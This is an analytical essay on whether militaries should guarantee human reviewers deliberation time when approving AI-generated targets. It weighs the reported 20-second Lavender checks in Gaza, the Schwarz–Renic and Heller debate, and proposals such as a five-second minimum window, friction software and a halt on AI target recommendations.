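# Requiring deliberation time and human judgment in AI-assisted military targeting

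## What was reported about human checks on AI-generated targets in Gaza?

Armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence and propose targets faster than their staff can examine them. The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each attack. How effective this safeguard is depends on what the person examines and for how long. This became a public controversy in April 2024, when Israeli journalists reported that an intelligence officer had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom software had marked for attack in Gaza. Scholars have since debated whether militaries should have to guarantee the approving person time to think.

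The software at issue is an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS), which analyses data and recommends targets or actions that a person then accepts or rejects. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and strikes targets without further approval once someone activates it. Several people handle an AI-DSS recommendation before a strike. The software searches phone records, drone footage and similar data, and flags a person or a building. An analyst examines the flag, and an intelligence officer approves the target. Other staff locate the target, choose a munition and estimate how many civilians the strike would harm. Lawyers may review the file, and a commander decides whether to strike.

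*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes how American units with only twenty people used the Pentagon's Maven Smart System to match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the Iraq war.

People who work with such software are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst may act on wrong advice, for example by approving a man as a target when the software has mistaken him for a militant. An analyst may also fail to act because the software raised no warning, and so overlook a family in a building.

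Either mistake can end in a breach of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules matter here:

- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may not aim at civilians.
- Proportionality: attackers may not strike if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
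- Precautions: attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians.

### The investigation of April 2024

The 20-second figure comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the sister news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call. It drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting first-hand. They described a program called Lavender, which the army fed data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program identified characteristics that these people shared, looked for the same characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and rated nearly everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit behind this work, lists things that can raise a rating in such a system, such as sharing a WhatsApp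 group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

A rating does not make anyone a target until somebody chooses the score that counts as high enough. According to B., a senior officer who used Lavender, that bar moved. On days when targets ran short the army attacked at a lower threshold, and at times the program also brought up police officers and civil defence workers. At its peak the list held 37,000 people. (The Israeli military denies that any such kill list existed.)

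Accounts of the war often confuse Lavender, which proposes people as targets, with a second program, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which proposes buildings and other structures. A former chief of staff said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that the Gospel produced 100 a day. But the 37,000 names, the accuracy figure and the 20 seconds all concern Lavender.

Lavender was an auxiliary tool for about two weeks. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and found that it had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army approved sweeping use of Lavender on that basis. If the same rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 entries were wrong.

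The estimate of 3,700 wrong entries is rough. If the sample had 400 entries, for instance, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, and the number of wrong entries could be anywhere from 2,600 to 4,800. The changing threshold probably matters more, since the sample measured accuracy at one time and a lower threshold would normally let in a larger share of mistakes. The definition of a Hamas operative was also loose. One source said that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, so a name could perhaps pass the sample check and still belong to someone IHL protects. Each entry was a potential target, so 3,700 is not a count of people the air force killed by mistake.

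The officers said that before a strike on the home of a suspected junior militant, the only human check on the program's choice was whether the target was a man. The army reasoned that a woman on the list was probably an error, because neither group has women in its military wing. B. said that telling a male voice from a female one does not take long. He spent 20 seconds on each target "at this stage", checked dozens a day, and felt that he had "zero added value as a human". After this check, permission to bomb was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

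So the 20 seconds are one officer's estimate for one step. They leave out the time for finding the home, choosing the bomb and estimating civilian deaths. Retellings have broadened the claim. Even +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up from the same month, attributes the figure to more than one officer and applies it to approving whole strikes.

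Still, the later steps also seem to have involved little scrutiny. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, without weighing each case. Checking that the target was male also could not catch what B. called the most common error, in which a militant had passed his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

### The military's answer

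The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) said that a trained analyst must independently examine whatever the software suggests, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander must decide on the strike after an individual assessment of the expected harm to civilians. It also said that no tool may be the sole basis for a target.

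The denial that the software predicts anything is hard to accept, because the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system of this kind in a 2023 lecture obtained by +972, and said that his people rank the results and set the threshold. The rest of the answer is harder to test because it consists of rules, and even real rules are weak evidence of what tired people did in October 2023. The statement does not specify how long an analyst's examination takes.

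Israeli lawyers have defended the procedure in more detail. Mimran, a former reserve legal adviser to the IDF's southern command, says in *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War* (in the journal *JUSTICE*, 2026) that the army confines AI to the early, intelligence-gathering phase. He says later stages add corroboration and legal review, and the final decisions take shape in a "Target Room" where legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers go over the suggestions. But he grants that a rapid flow of suggestions can be seen as falling short of the duty of precautions if it leaves no room for meaningful human judgment.

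The military and the officers could both be telling the truth. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, war crimes researcher Elliott (2024) suggests that the military describes what the tools are for and how the process should run, while the officers describe what people did with them under pressure. He notes that the IDF has not explicitly denied the reported 20-second checks. He also tries to test the pace against the military's announcements, which claimed 3,600 targets struck in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimates that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty at a time.

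His numbers would give each lawyer about 17 minutes per target, if every file went to a lawyer. That is not much time for a judgment about a family home, but it is much longer than 20 seconds. Those hours also fell before the army approved the sweeping use of Lavender, so the calculation is evidence of haste in general but only weak evidence about Lavender. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a reply to Elliott that not all target files require a lawyer's review, and that scholars should treat reporting from unnamed sources with extreme caution.

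### What later reporting adds

Kahn and her co-authors go further than Elliott. In a footnote, they write that the account that operators had only seconds to decide was "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected Israel's rules of engagement, meaning the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. They cite only Dwoskin's 2024 Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, which drew on documents and more than a dozen people, many of them anonymous.

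That source supports them only in part. It reports that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours, which is at least nine times as long as B.'s 20 seconds. It also says the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one when the war began. But a soldier told The Washington Post that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Another person said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

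This last detail is the check that B. described, and it seems unlikely to take minutes. The reporting does not fully support the footnote. The footnote's point about confidence levels is good, though the clearest evidence for it is in Abraham's investigation, where B. describes the army lowering the threshold.

Outsiders cannot tell how much the two investigations confirm each other, because some of the same people may have spoken to both. The Guardian's coverage adds less confirmation than it may seem to, because +972 had shared its accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

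The evidence is strongest that the rules were permissive. Kingsley and other New York Times reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (2024). They found that an order of 7 October 2023 let officers endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. Country News reported that the military acknowledged its rules of engagement had changed after that day but insisted its methods remained lawful.

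The sourcing for these claims therefore varies considerably. The IDF names both tools and says that its analysts use them, and in November 2023 it announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. In two investigations, anonymous sources described Lavender's scoring and a check limited to the target's sex. The list of 37,000 and the 90 percent figure come from the officers Abraham interviewed, and the 20-second figure comes from B. alone.

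Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026), an article on an activist site, reports that 24 Israeli intelligence personnel broke military secrecy for the documentary *NAZA* and that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu is demanding criminal indictments. If any of the personnel describe the human check on targets, their testimony might give the 20-second figure a second source or correct it.

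### Biased operators or a permissive policy

Even if everything the officers said is true, it would not show automation bias in the ordinary sense. B. knew that about one name in ten was wrong. The army had in effect told its officers to treat Lavender's output as an order, nobody had to look at the raw intelligence, and superiors shouted for more targets. An officer who passes a name under those instructions is carrying out a policy. Another of Abraham's sources defended the policy, saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and that one had to live with the errors. Kahn and colleagues similarly treat over-reliance as human error unless standing procedures instruct operators to follow the algorithm without critical thought.

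Bias may have entered earlier. Officers ran fuller checks at first and dropped them once the program seemed to be right most of the time. That could be over-reliance or reasonable trust. B. said he had more confidence in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and he may have a point. Settling the question would require the error rate of human analysts on the same names, which neither investigation gives. The ethicists Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz put more of the blame on the tools, whose purpose they take to be "target expansion, not refinement".

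The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If analysts trust the software too much, then training, a clearer display of the evidence and more time to study it might improve the check. If commanders have decided to accept one wrong name in ten and up to 20 dead civilians for a junior militant, more careful analysts will change little. The order's threshold, its rule on corroboration and its limit on civilian deaths then have to change.

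A shortage of staff time probably does not explain the 20-second checks either. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If each worked eight hours a day, they could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names in a little over two weeks. They also had to vet the Gospel's targets, and commanders wanted results at once, but the war went on for many months. Extra time would not have helped much if officers were still only listening to confirm that the target was a man, because B. could do that in 20 seconds.

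## Why do Schwarz and Renic say that speed defeats human judgment?

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, and Neil Renic, who teaches military ethics at the University of New South Wales, had made most of their case before anyone reported a 20-second check. They began with autonomous weapons, arguing in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) that people kill with less restraint when killing becomes a matter of calculating and sorting, and that these weapons make the problem worse.

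Schwarz and Renic object to "intensified systematization", meaning violence in which calculation, classification and optimisation come before everything else. They do not object to organised warfare as such. Armies have always worked systematically, and IHL is itself a fixed set of rules. Their examples range from the Boer War to the Nazi camps, though they say that autonomous weapons are not morally close to those mass killings.

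Systematic killing first changes how the killers see their targets. A system sorts people into categories, which hide the differences that might show a particular person should be left alone. In Vietnam, the US Defense Department under Robert McNamara measured success by the number of enemy dead, which gave soldiers a reason to class almost anyone as an enemy. A conical hat or loose black clothing could make someone a suspect. The American drone programme is a closer parallel to AI targeting. Officials first justified it as a way to kill confirmed senior terrorists, but they loosened that standard as strikes became routine. One intelligence source said that analysts stopped using a target's name and saw only a "selector", an identifier such as a phone number.

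Schwarz and Renic argue that the same process wears down the people who do the killing. They rely on the American psychologist Herbert Kelman, who asked in 1973 how people who do not seem evil come to take part in mass murder. Kelman thought hatred of the victims was only part of the answer. He named authorisation, routinisation and dehumanisation as conditions that weaken the usual inhibitions against violence.

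### Kelman's three processes at an officer's desk

Suppose that an intelligence officer has a queue of 100 names that software has scored, and must accept or reject each one.

In Kelman's account, authorisation lets a person take part in violence without really making a decision, because a legitimate authority has ordered or quietly approved it. Renic and Schwarz extend this to computers. The officer defers to the program because he cannot see how it reached its score and it seems neutral and better informed than he is. They treat automation bias as deference of this kind, and they think it affects every rank. The officer accepts the fourteenth name because the score is high and somebody above him chose the threshold. His commander may assume that the officer checked it.

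By the sixtieth name, the officer has a routine. Kelman thought that routinisation leaves people fewer decisions to make and keeps their attention on the details of a task rather than its meaning. The officer's job is to check quickly and correctly whether each entry meets the criteria, and nobody at his desk is responsible for asking whether the criteria are too broad. Renic and Schwarz consider this a serious loss, because rules sometimes cover people they should not, and somebody has to pause over a doubtful case to notice.

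Dehumanisation affects both the target and the officer. The target appears to the officer as an identifier, a score and a location, and Kelman held that moral principles stop restraining people once they no longer see a victim as human. He also thought that a person who only obeys and repeats loses some of his own humanity, because he no longer acts on his own values.

In December 2023, Renic and Schwarz applied this scheme to the Gospel in *Inhuman-in-the-loop*. They were not much reassured that people still approved its targets. They wrote that operators probably do not know what data the system was trained on, how its success rate was measured, or how its frequent updates affect its accuracy. Dehumanisation works slightly differently with the Gospel than with a list of names, because the officer sees a structure, and the people inside it may appear only as an estimate.

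Speed clearly worsens only one of the three processes, by making the work more routine. An officer with an hour for each name could still defer to a score he has no way to examine, and he would still be looking at an identifier. If Kelman's scheme is right, extra time by itself would leave much of the problem in place.

The evidence is also indirect. Renic and Schwarz argue from history and from a theory Kelman developed to explain atrocities, and they did not observe officers approving targets. Their argument may be enough to show that the danger is real, but it cannot show at what pace judgment fails or how often.

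### Speed and the pull towards action

In *Gaza war*, an April 2024 article on Lavender for The Conversation, Schwarz argued that acceleration creates a general sense of urgency, which favours action over inaction. Under that pressure, she wrote, ideas such as "collateral damage" and "military necessity", which should restrain violence, become ways of permitting more of it. She does not explain how this happens. One plausible reason is that an officer has to justify the delay when rejecting a name but can move on to the next after accepting one.

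Her main evidence from outside Israel is the Pentagon's Maven system. She quotes the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, who reported that an operator could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. A US army officer learning the system described agreeing with it as "Accept. Accept, Accept".

The Maven figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is the maximum rate at which an operator can approve targets and doesn't show how much other staff examined a target before or after the sign-off. When Schwarz and Renic used the figure again in 2025, they wrote that decision-makers are "empowered, and required" to approve that many, but the words they quote from Manson support only "empowered". The older rate also raises a problem for their argument. Two minutes may not be long enough to think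 about whether somebody should die, so if 45 seconds is too short for human judgment, the time allowed without Maven may also have been too short. Schwarz and Renic could accept this, since they think the problem is older than AI, but it suggests that seconds per target are a poor measure of the problem.

Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, uses the usual term "action bias" for the pull towards action. Goalkeepers show it when they dive for a penalty although they could stay where they are. His article is about political leaders deciding whether to go to war, and he cites Lavender's 20-second check as an imperfect parallel, without saying that the figure was one officer's estimate. Leaders often have days to decide and can send a question back to their advisers. An officer with a queue of targets has less freedom, so the bias might well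 be stronger in targeting, but Renic does not measure it in either setting.

Schwarz makes the most sweeping statement in *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), where she calls AI's emphasis on speed "utterly incompatible with ethical deliberation". She understands ethics as a practice between people, without a fixed end point. In her view, someone making a moral decision needs the capacity and space to reflect on their own position and that of the people affected, and someone who decides to kill should have to wrestle with the responsibility. AI, by contrast, works best on closed problems, quickly and in bulk. She is also hostile to moral philosophy that treats killing as a puzzle with adjustable variables, as in the many versions of the trolley problem, because she thinks it trains people to reason about death as a computer would.

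For Schwarz, judgment means more than checking facts. An officer working through a queue of targets must decide whether a man is a militant and whether to kill him, perhaps at home with his family. More accurate software helps with the first decision, but Schwarz's concern about speed is mostly about the second, so higher accuracy does not answer her argument.

Still, "utterly incompatible" is too strong as a claim about the software. A commander can spend a week considering a file that a program assembled in seconds. The pace of the decision depends on what the military wants, which is usually to use the output as fast as it arrives. Her claim is much easier to defend as a criticism of that wish.

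### What they ask for

Across these texts, Schwarz and Renic ask for four things:

- Room to reflect. In Just Security's *Beyond Law* (2024) they wrote that ethics needs "reflexivity, space, and often time". Renic asks for "slack" in decisions to go to war, meaning that governments should accept some inefficiency so that people can weigh legal, moral and political concerns.
- Operators who understand the system. Militaries would have to train them in its parameters, its strengths and weaknesses, and the way it changes over time.
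- "Maximally restrictive ideas" about the use of violence. Schwarz wants to ask more of the people involved in AI-enabled war, and to get them used to thinking of the humans on their screens as humans.
- Refusal of speed and scale as aims. Schwarz puts this first among the things that taking ethics seriously would require.

In seven texts, from *Crimes of Dispassion* to Renic's article of January 2026, Schwarz and Renic never say how long an officer should take to decide on a target, and they set out no procedure for approving one. Renic comes closest when he recommends testing for "suffocation points", the places in a chain of decisions where people can no longer exercise meaningful control. He counts both the inclination to reason ethically and the ability to override the machine as parts of control, and he wants research on which interfaces preserve them. But he was writing about decisions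 to go to war, and he gives no method for the test or standard for passing it. A targeting staff could adapt the idea, for instance by finding the pace at which officers stop rejecting names they should reject.

Schwarz and Renic do not propose a fixed waiting period, so citing them in support of one goes beyond what they wrote. The omission looks deliberate. In *Beyond Law* they warned that ethical deliberation offers no checklist. Schwarz adds that written principles do not guarantee ethical conduct and, drawing on Hannah Arendt, that people grow more attached to having rules than to what the rules contain. *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, which Schwarz published in September 2026, makes a similar complaint about "responsible AI", because she thinks a focus on legal compliance risks hollowing out ethical thought. Someone with these views could easily see a fixed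 waiting period as one more box to tick, with the officer waiting until the time is up and then accepting the named target.

### Reform or rejection

Schwarz and Renic's demands are in tension. Training operators, keeping slack and testing for suffocation points are reforms that make sense only if the military keeps the software. In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a collection for the Australian Army's journal, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic ask whether operators can realistically remain more than "morally inert actioning devices". They leave the question open, which suggests that Renic does not think reform is hopeless. *Crimes of Dispassion* quotes Barack Obama as saying that the machinery of drone strikes was becoming too easy and that he had to impose changes to slow it down. Renic and Schwarz use thequote to show how standards slip,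 but it is also some evidence that a leader can slow such a system.

In other passages, Schwarz and Renic leave little room for reform. They close *Inhuman-in-the-loop* by claiming that targeting systems built for speed and scale "will forever make difficult" the restrained use of force, and add that a military with more regard for restraint would not automatically escape the problem. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, they reject the proposal that a better process for combining people with machines would solve it, because this accepts that the system's logic should govern killing. They conclude that people who want to make war more humane should look elsewhere than autonomous weapons.

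"Difficult" is weaker than "impossible", though, and Schwarz and Renic rejected the better process in an argument about autonomous weapons. Most of what they wrote suggests that they object to using software to gain speed and scale. A military that gave up both could still use software to check targets that its analysts had already chosen, for example by looking for signs that a family had moved back into a building. Their argument gives little reason to forbid that, as long as the analysts did not treat the lack of a warning as proof that the building was empty.

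In practice this position comes close to rejecting these tools, because armies buy them mainly for their speed and scale. It also goes well beyond a demand for deliberation time. More time to consider each name on a list of tens of thousands would probably not satisfy Schwarz and Renic, because the list would be just as long.

### Heller's objection

Heller (2023), a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare these weapons with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, resists fear and rage, and reliably does what he has decided to do. No such soldier exists, since decades of psychological research show that bias, emotion and physical limits distort human decisions, especially in danger. Heller therefore expects that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with IHL better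 than soldiers do.

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz grant that angry and frightened people commit atrocities, but say that this account leaves out cold, orderly killing, which autonomous weapons are more likely to accelerate than to prevent.

In their full reply, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (May 2025), Schwarz and Renic deny that any critic's case depends on humans being good. People made IHL with human capacities and failings in mind, and Schwarz and Renic doubt that a machine with no conception of the value of life can fit into it. They say Heller himself compares real soldiers with an ideal machine. They trace two of his accuracy figures to the companies that sell the products. One of these, nearly 95 percent for detecting weapons, came from a promotional video for a scanner meant for places like shopping malls and hotels. This criticism is fair. Their broader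 doubts about the technology will become outdated sooner, since the computer-vision studies they cite appeared in 2020 and 2024.

Heller, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), agrees that nobody should take company claims on trust. He says a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it shows that the weapon complies with IHL at least as well as human soldiers would. He argues that if Schwarz and Renic refuse to compare humans with machines at all, they would have to forbid a weapon even if it killed fewer civilians, but if they merely expect machines to do worse, evidence could change their minds. He also complains that they never explain why an attacker who understands what death means would kill fewer people.

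Heller calls Schwarz and Renic ambivalent, which is a little unfair. They make two arguments, that war is not only a matter of technical effectiveness and that, even if it were, these weapons would fall short. But if the weapons improved enough, only the first argument would remain. Schwarz and Renic would then have to say whether they would accept more civilian deaths to keep the decision in human hands, which they have not done.

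### What carries over to decision support

Heller's demand for a comparison with human performance applies fully to AI-assisted targeting, and the error rate of analysts working without Lavender is still missing. His point about idealised humans may even be a bigger problem for a rule on deliberation time than for a ban on autonomous weapons. Such a rule assumes that an officer with more time will use it to think, but the officer may be exhausted or want revenge.

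The argument that machines do not understand killing applies less well to an AI-DSS, because a person who does understand killing still approves each target. Schwarz and Renic answer that approval has itself become mechanical, and they cite the Maven rate. Their answer turns a philosophical objection into a claim about how people behave, which experiments could test.

Heller's view of the law also doesn't fit decision support well. He says that IHL mostly depends on what a soldier can see, such as a uniform, a tank or raised hands, so applying it largely means recognising objects. But Lavender's targets wore no uniform, so the program had to infer their membership, and no one can tell from an image whether a strike on a family home is proportionate.

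Heller addressed decision support directly only in his reply to Marta Bo, another critic in the same symposium. He accepts that Israel's use of Lavender and the Gospel is a "significant cause for concern", but says that automation bias does harm only when the machine's advice is wrong. When the advice is right, the danger is that people will reject it, which is known as algorithm aversion. In experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, researchers found this aversion instead of the automation bias that many had feared, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Heller concludes that people should be in the loop only when we cannot trust the machine.

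That is too simple for a tool that is right nine times in ten, because nobody knows beforehand which recommendations are wrong. A human check is worth having if it catches errors that the software misses without rejecting too many correct recommendations.

Accuracy also leaves out scale, where Schwarz and Renic's argument is strongest. Suppose that analysts choose 100 targets and get 10 wrong, and that with software they choose 1,000 and get 50 wrong. The error rate has halved, but there are five times as many wrong targets. This should trouble Heller, who cares about how many civilians die, unless the additional strikes shorten the war enough to make up for it. Spending more time on each target might bring the 50 down, but to be sure of getting back to 10, a military would probably also have to approve fewer targets.

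## What would a rule requiring time and judgment contain?

The IHL duty of precautions affects how long an attacker should take, but it doesn't set a specific time. In *The 'Need' for Speed*, legal scholars Bo and Dorsey treat the obligation to do "everything feasible to verify" a target as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the relevant treaty. They also say that armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians throughout an operation.

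How long verification should take depends on what is "feasible", which states generally understand as what is practically possible in the circumstances, counting both humanitarian and military considerations. A patrol under fire may have seconds to verify a target, while a staff planning to bomb a house may have hours. If the man they suspect will sleep there until morning, the staff can usually spend one of those hours checking that he is the right man.

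Bo and Dorsey's argument is strongest when an army chose to hurry. They quote an Israeli source who told +972 Magazine that the army sometimes shelled a wide area around a phone's rough location to save time, "instead of doing a little more work". If a little more work would have located the phone more precisely, that work was feasible, and the duty probably required it.

But the law also allows for haste. Watson notes in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (2026) that commanders must decide in good faith on the information they have at the time, even under time pressure. A commander could also argue that hitting hundreds of targets in the first days of a war has military value of its own, which would count in deciding what was feasible. Bo and Dorsey doubt that an army can comply while it aims to produce as many targets as possible, but they do not say how much checking would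 be enough.

### What US policy and the UN talks cover

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not define the phrase. A bigger problem is that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, such as a missile that picks its own target, but not software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets (Rosen and Anderson-Samways, *AI Decision Support Systems*).

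The directive's definitions were still in dispute in July 2026, when Tan (2026) called for an update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A clearer definition of an autonomous weapon would not by itself bring decision support under the directive. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* defends current practice by arguing that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders make the final decision. The IDF made much the same argument about Gaza, but this argument does not establish how much the analysts actually do.

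The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it has no legal force and sets no minimum time for a decision.

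States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 in UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks could produce binding rules, but *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) notes that they have dealt only with those weapons. A working definition from November 2024 describes a system that selects and engages a target "without intervention by a human user". An AI-DSS with a human approver falls outside it, however little the approver does. A treaty with this definition might even give armies a reason to keep an approver who only clicks a button.

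Such a treaty is not close either. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, and Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". After a night of concessions, the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without settling its legal status, an outcome Schwarz called a "damp squib".

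Bo and Dorsey would keep decision support out of these talks because adding it could stall the work on weapons. They prefer that the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee take it up. The Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024, and scholars including Dorsey submitted their views, but these steps fall far short of a rule on targeting.

A group of US senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March 2026 to ask about civilian casualties in the war with Iran. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Commanders could learn from such assessments how often a program is wrong, but the assessments would not give the officer using it more time to decide.

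Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI decision-support systems. A named person would be accountable for each attack that relied on AI to generate or recommend the target, and operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. The Pentagon would need to define "carefully", or the word could be as vague as "appropriate".

### A five-second minimum

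In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, asked Congress to write a minimum decision window of five seconds into law. Commanders could waive the window when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defences that cannot wait would be exempt, including Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds, and systems that intercept artillery and mortar rounds.

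ARI describes the scope in two ways. Its policy paper places the window before an "autonomous lethal engagement", which suggests weapons that would otherwise fire by themselves. Its shorter article, *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, places the five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack. Only the second version would clearly cover a program like Lavender.

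The number comes mainly from research on drivers who take back control from an automated car. In ARI's summary, drivers with less than about three seconds cannot form a minimal picture of the situation. Understanding improves with more time up to about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less and less. For an upper limit, ARI cites research on combat identification, in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made people worse at telling friend from enemy.

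Neither kind of study fits target approval well. A driver has to see where the other cars are, while an intelligence officer has to judge whether a man belongs to an armed group, and the evidence for that may not be on the screen. The ten-second result is about stale information, but a file does not get much older while an officer thinks about it for ten seconds.

ARI's own military example also suggests that the window should be longer. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, and its operator had less than ten seconds between detecting the aircraft and the missile's impact. ARI writes that an operator cannot take in a recommendation and override it in ten seconds or less. If so, five seconds would usually be too short. ARI partly concedes this, calling the window "a floor, not a ceiling" and saying that time is necessary but insufficient.

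ARI's argument about defaults is better. With a legal minimum, a weapon that fires without waiting for a person becomes an exception that a commander has to justify. That could matter a good deal for autonomous weapons, though commanders may ask for waivers in the fast engagements that worry ARI.

The minimum would change almost nothing for decision support. B. reported spending 20 seconds on each name, which is four times the minimum. Even a one-second glance might comply, because the time is measured from the recommendation to the attack, and the army still had to locate the man and choose a bomb after the check. A useful rule would have to measure the time a person spends examining the evidence. Software could record which files an officer opened and for how long, although an officer can leave a file open without reading it.

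### Friction, training and authority

Other proposals focus more on what the officer does in the time available. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two kinds of software that add friction. A "Reflection Machine" asks the user questions, such as why the program made a recommendation and what else might explain the data. A "defeater" gives the user a reason for doubt, either a weakness in the data or evidence for a different conclusion.

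Their main example of a defeater is medical, but a defeater might also catch the most common error that B. described, in which a militant had given his phone to a relative. The program could show that the phone's daily movements changed last month and now follow a school timetable, which an officer who only listens for a male voice would miss.

The Delft researchers acknowledge that these tools have limits. Users need at least a little time to reflect, so the tools don't help when a decision must be made in seconds. Users may learn to answer the questions by rote, and if the software raises too many doubts, they may ignore them all. The paper is a philosophical argument for a design and includes no trial with targeting staff.

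Jovchevski and colleagues also point out that when an organisation demands a long justification from anyone who departs from the software's advice, disagreeing becomes burdensome and people stop doing it. It would be easy to write a targeting rule that has this effect. The rule should instead require officers to write down their reasons for accepting a name and let them reject one with a click.

The officer also needs the authority to act on doubts. ARI wants training, screens that show the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect their staff to question it. ARI would also require suppliers to list a system's known failures and the uses for which it is unsuitable. Schwarz and Renic similarly demand that operators understand the software.

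A rule requiring time and judgment would not help much if superiors punished officers for slowing down. A guaranteed ten minutes for each name would have done little for the officers who used Lavender under pressure to produce more targets. Jovchevski and colleagues say the Lavender errors were wrongful use of the system, rather than automation bias, if the officers had no reasonable time to verify the names. The rule could also let an officer send a name back for more intelligence and bar the commander from approving it until someone had answered the officer's question.

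### A halt to AI-generated targets

Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* goes further than any of these proposals. The organisation, which campaigns for limits on weapons, wants states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. It wants those rules to keep AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions and to let people refuse to have their personal data fed into such systems. States would have to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm these cause.

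A "primary basis" test is stricter than the IDF's rule that no tool may be the sole basis for a target. One intercepted call that seems to support a high score would satisfy the IDF's rule, even if the target was still chosen mainly because of the score.

A halt would also deprive armies of whatever accuracy the software adds. Article 36 replies that the benefits to civilians are so far imagined, and that the actual pattern has been more attacks with little human evaluation, which matches what the officers reported from Gaza. But a halt would need the consent of the governments whose armies gain most from these tools, and in November those governments could not even agree to negotiate about autonomous weapons. A halt is the proposal closest to Schwarz and Renic's position, because it would shorten the list of targets as well as slow the people who work through it.

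### Time per target and number of attacks

Even a much longer minimum review time would not by itself limit the number of attacks. Suppose a hypothetical team of 20 reviewers, each working ten hours a day, has to go through 37,000 names, the reported peak of Lavender's list.

| Time per name | Total review time | Time for 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed to finish in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | about 51 hours | under 3 hours | about 5 |
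| 20 seconds | about 206 hours | about 1 day | about 21 |
| 10 minutes | about 6,170 hours | about 31 days | about 620 |

If each name takes ten minutes instead of 20 seconds, the same 20 people need a month instead of a day. But a commander could restore the old pace by assigning about 620 reviewers, and a large army could probably find them. If Maven lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, an army that kept a third of the people it no longer needed could give every name ten minutes and lose hardly any speed.

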